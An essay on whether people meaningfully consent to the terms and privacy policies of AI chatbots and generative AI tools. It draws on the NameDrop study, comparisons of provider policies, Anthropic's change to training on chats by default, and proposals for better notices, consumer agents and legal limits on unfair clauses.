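In a post for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Obar uses both NameDrop studies to argue that companies may be training AI on data from people who never meaningfully agreed to it. Obar reasons that people who miss a clause taking their child or kidney might well miss one about sharing their data for AI development. Canada's Parliament was then debating Bill C-27, a privacy and AI bill that lapsed in January 2025.

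This is a fair inference for a clause buried in a long contract. Most students left the terms too quickly for the wording of most clauses to affect them. A clause about AI training would also look more ordinary than one about children, so even people who read it might not object.

For Obar, meaningful consent requires people to understand how their information is used now and what could result from that later. The NameDrop experiment shows that most people don't even read the text they would need to understand. It doesn't show how many would understand an AI training clause, or refuse it, if they did read it.

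### Who else cites it

Other writers on AI terms agree that hardly anyone reads them, but most rely on different evidence. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of six chatbots' terms, cites the NameDrop study directly. It cites the study for the claim that people don't read terms, which the experiment supports well. It also cites it for the claims that people don't understand terms and that information overload is a problem, but the experiment didn't test comprehension, and its evidence on overload was only correlational.

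King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, rely instead on a 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take hundreds of hours, and on surveys of people's mistaken beliefs about what policies promise. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, say it is well known that users tend not to read terms. They cite research on how long and complex policies have become, and Steinfeld's eye-tracking experiment. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, use as evidence the browsing records that Bakos and colleagues collected from software shoppers.

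Pasquale and Carter (2025) probably also cite the NameDrop study indirectly in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*. They never name the study, but they cite a 2016 NPR report by Shankar Vedantam to support the claim that consumers don't read policies. This is very likely his report on the NameDrop study, which he covered for NPR, according to SBS's *A (fake, but still) terms-of-service contract*.

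The argument that people don't read AI companies' terms therefore doesn't depend on the NameDrop experiment. However, none of these authors watched anyone sign up for a chatbot. They all assume that people treat ChatGPT's terms as they treated those of earlier websites, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### What chatbot users agree to

King and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They started from each company's main policy, followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot, and opened accounts to collect the documents a new user would see. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's privacy law.

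After allowing for a change that Anthropic announced in August, the researchers found that all six companies appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's case is the least certain, because the researchers found the practice described only in a notice in the chatbot, not in the company's written policies. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Business customers' data was typically left out of training by default.

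Much of this information was hard to find even for someone willing to read. Nearly every company disclosed some practices only in secondary policies or FAQ pages, so a chatbot user who reads the whole main privacy policy may still not learn what happens to their chats. The researchers needed six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, whereas NameDrop had only two documents, which a student could have read in full in under 50 minutes.

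Pandit and colleagues had similar trouble with the terms of service for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. They archived 21 documents in November 2025 and had two people answer 59 questions about each service. In 86 cases, about a quarter of the total, one reader found something the other did not, or the two found different things. A colleague with experience of legal terms settled these cases. If trained readers with a list of questions disagree this often, an ordinary user who reads the terms once will probably misunderstand some of them.

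All six sets of terms made users solely responsible for their prompts and the chatbot's output, and let the company suspend or close accounts for violations. Users can't inspect the model or control the instructions the company adds to their prompts, so even a careful user could break these rules unknowingly. None of the companies promised accuracy, and all could change the service without notice. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the customer lived. Pandit and colleagues consider that clause unfair under EU consumer law and several others potentially unfair, although this is their interpretation, not a court ruling.

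Newman and Sawicki, both US law professors, studied a much wider range of products. Their research assistants downloaded the terms of 86 generative AI tools between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants coded each tool's terms.

| What the terms provide | Products (of 86) |
|---|---|
| The provider excludes or limits warranties | 84 (98%) |
| The provider, but not the user, may change the terms | 76 (88%) |
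| The user must cover certain losses of the provider | 75 (87%) |
| The provider gets a license to what the user submits | 73 (85%) |
| The user gives up negligence claims | 73 (85%) |
| Disputes go to arbitration, often with exceptions | 47 (55%) |
| The provider covers the user for some copyright claims | 2 (2%) |

The clause in the third row could be expensive for users. If a copyright owner sues the provider over a picture that a user generated, the provider may be able to demand the cost from the user, who had no way of knowing that the picture resembled someone's work. Some courts might refuse to enforce such a clause, but it is a far more realistic example of a harmful term that people could accept without noticing than the study's first-born child clause. Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries, which found them in 66%.

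Some companies don't seem to have read their own terms. Newman and Sawicki found that Adept AI had published a template that still had the placeholder "[State/Country]" where the governing law should be named. Janitor AI's terms sent disputes to the courts of a nonexistent county, Netherlands County, California.

### Anthropic changes its default

The students in the study chose whether to accept NameDrop's terms when they signed up, but many customers of AI companies have already joined when the company changes what it does with their data. Until September 2025, as King and colleagues describe, Anthropic trained on conversations with its chatbot Claude only if the user had opted in. That August, it announced that it would train on them unless the user opted out. It would also keep users' chats for five years, or for 30 days if they opted out.

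Anthropic gave existing users the choice in a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch, which was set to on by default. Someone who clicked "Accept" without looking would have agreed to training, while under the old policy the same person would have stayed out of it. When people don't read, the company's default largely determines what they have consented to.

The new default was still in place in the terms Pandit and colleagues archived that November, with one exception to the opt-out: if a user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic could train on the conversation even if the user had opted out. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything*, Christakis (2026) checked five chatbots in February 2026 and found that all of them trained on consumer chats by default. One, which is not named in the summary of findings, still tied the training choice to storage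 for 30 days or five years, the same periods King and colleagues report for Anthropic. Users could avoid the longer period by deleting a chat.

The NameDrop results can't be used to estimate how many Claude users left the switch on. A single switch takes much less effort to deal with than an 8,000-word policy, and people in Steinfeld's experiment did spend time on a short text when it appeared on the screen. King and colleagues expect most users to keep the default, but they base this on general research about defaults, not on figures from Anthropic. The NameDrop finding fits the exception for ratings better. A person who clicks a thumbs-down probably thinks they are complaining about an answer, and what else the click means is explained in a document they are unlikely to have opened.

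### People who could not have known

Reading the terms more carefully would not have helped some of the people whose data companies now use for AI. Someone who joined Facebook in 2010 could have read every word of its policies without learning that Meta would one day use posts, photos and captions for generative AI. Unlike the students in the study, who ignored information in front of them, this person never had it. Most AI providers reserve the right to change their terms, so their customers may later be in the same position.

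Other people never faced a choice. Five of the six companies that King and colleagues studied say they collect publicly available web data for training, and OpenAI and Meta acknowledge that it may include personal information. People whose names and histories appear on someone else's website were not asked to accept any terms. Neither were the shoppers in one of Obar's examples, who walk into a mall where cameras record footage that could train an AI system. The NameDrop experiment provides no evidence about either group, and a better sign-up screen would not help them.

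### When a few readers are enough

In July 2025, users of the file-transfer service WeTransfer noticed that its new terms would let the company use their files to improve machine-learning models. Many were artists and designers who took this to mean WeTransfer would train AI on their work, and they said so on social media. The company replied that it did not use AI to process customers' files. It then rewrote the clause without mentioning machine learning.

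This looks like a success for the informed minority, although it probably took far fewer readers than the economic theory requires. Those readers were likely a tiny share of WeTransfer's customers, but they told the rest, so the company had to worry about people who had never opened the terms.

It also gave up very little, if it really had no plans to train AI on the files. Bakos and colleagues thought a few readers might win this kind of small concession. Chats are worth much more to a company that builds chatbots, and Anthropic kept its change of default even though that got plenty of publicity too.

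### Better notices

Obar wants to keep consent and improve what people see before they give it. He and the designer David Gelb made four TikTok-style videos about AI and privacy to accompany written policies, and showed them to focus groups. In *Vertical "Just-in-Time" Privacy Policy Videos for Social Media Mobile Apps* (2024), they recommend short live-action videos that follow social media trends and represent marginalized communities. One participant said, "Videos over documents any day", and some thought a video might lead them to read the policy too.

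The main difficulty is that participants wanted videos of less than a minute. Obar and Gelb say that a notice about AI should cover at least the training data, the algorithms and the automated results that feed into an organization's decisions. They concede that this is hard to fit into such a short video and suggest making a series, but a person in a hurry to join may not watch even the first one. The focus groups also recorded only what people said they liked, and in Xiao and colleagues' layout experiment, such preferences poorly predicted reading. To find out whether videos work, researchers would have to put one on a sign-up page with a "skip" button and test what people knew afterwards.

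The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave a broader defense of notice in 2012, arguing that critics had mostly shown that long texts fail. He said a product can also inform people through the experience of using it, as when a phone camera makes a shutter sound. Chatbots could give this kind of notice. Christakis found that all five providers reserved the right to have people read users' conversations, but only Gemini warned users in the interface.

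A warning of this kind reaches people just as they are about to type something private, unlike a policy they accepted months earlier. But they must still choose between accepting the practice and no longer using the service for that purpose. Christakis argues that telling people not to share sensitive information, while designing a product that encourages them to share it, risks shifting responsibility onto them.

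### Agents that say no

If people won't read terms of service, software could do it for them. Pasquale and Carter imagine an "automated consumer agent" that briefly interviews a person about privacy and then rejects any terms that conflict with their wishes. It would reject terms rather than negotiate them because companies almost never negotiate with individual customers.

Pasquale and Carter's proposal assumes that the law has already changed. They are responding to the scholars Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who want courts to stop treating most online boilerplate as a contract. Companies would then have to ask for what they want in short, clear terms. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even those, particularly now that they can have a chatbot read for them, so they propose the agent.

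The technology at least partly exists. CLAUDETTE, a system that researchers trained on 50 consumer contracts and described in 2019, detected about 80% of potentially unfair clauses, and current language models are far more capable. But if an agent refuses a chatbot's terms today, its owner can't use the chatbot. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest a law to stop companies from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms.

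They worry mainly about who would supply the agents. Technology companies could produce lenient ones that play down the risks of a clause, and promote them through the app stores they control. The authors compare this to search engines, where paid results have become harder to tell from the rest. They suggest that governments could license agents, require them to act in the user's interest, or pay for public ones. They don't discuss the further problem that the agent would itself be an AI product with terms of service that someone would have to read. All 86 products in Newman and Sawicki's sample had terms.

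### Limits on what terms may say

Newman and Sawicki would rather stop relying on consent. They argue that stricter consent rules can backfire, because a company that follows the required steps gets a clearer right to enforce a harmful term. They want lawmakers to void certain one-sided clauses, such as those that make users pay for the provider's copyright losses. Voiding such clauses fits the NameDrop result better than the other proposals do, because it would protect a student who spent 14 seconds on the terms as much as one who read them all.

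One objection is that a void clause can still do harm. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts and workers kept obeying them. A chatbot user who reads that they can't sue may likewise give up without asking a lawyer. Newman and Sawicki respond that the law should also penalize companies for using such clauses, especially in combination. If a state banned only class-action waivers, for example, a provider could still cap damages at $50 and require customers to sue in its home court.

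Europe's experience suggests that enforcement matters as much as the rules. The EU has had a directive against unfair consumer terms since 1993, but Pandit and colleagues still found potentially unfair clauses in the terms of all six chatbots they studied. They propose new rules for AI services and want consumer authorities to investigate.

The rules could also change the default. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require companies to get users' opt-in before training on their chats, so that people who ignore the question keep their data out. The NameDrop result supports this only if the opt-in is separate from signing up. If clicking the sign-up button counted as opting in, most people would probably opt in without noticing.

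Political support is the other obstacle. Pasquale and Carter accept that strong regulation may be the best solution, but they think it exceedingly unlikely at the US federal level, so they offer agents as a second-best. Newman and Sawicki see more hope in the states. They also point to a July 2025 Senate bill that would void some AI terms, but only arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, and only in lawsuits over the misuse of personal data.
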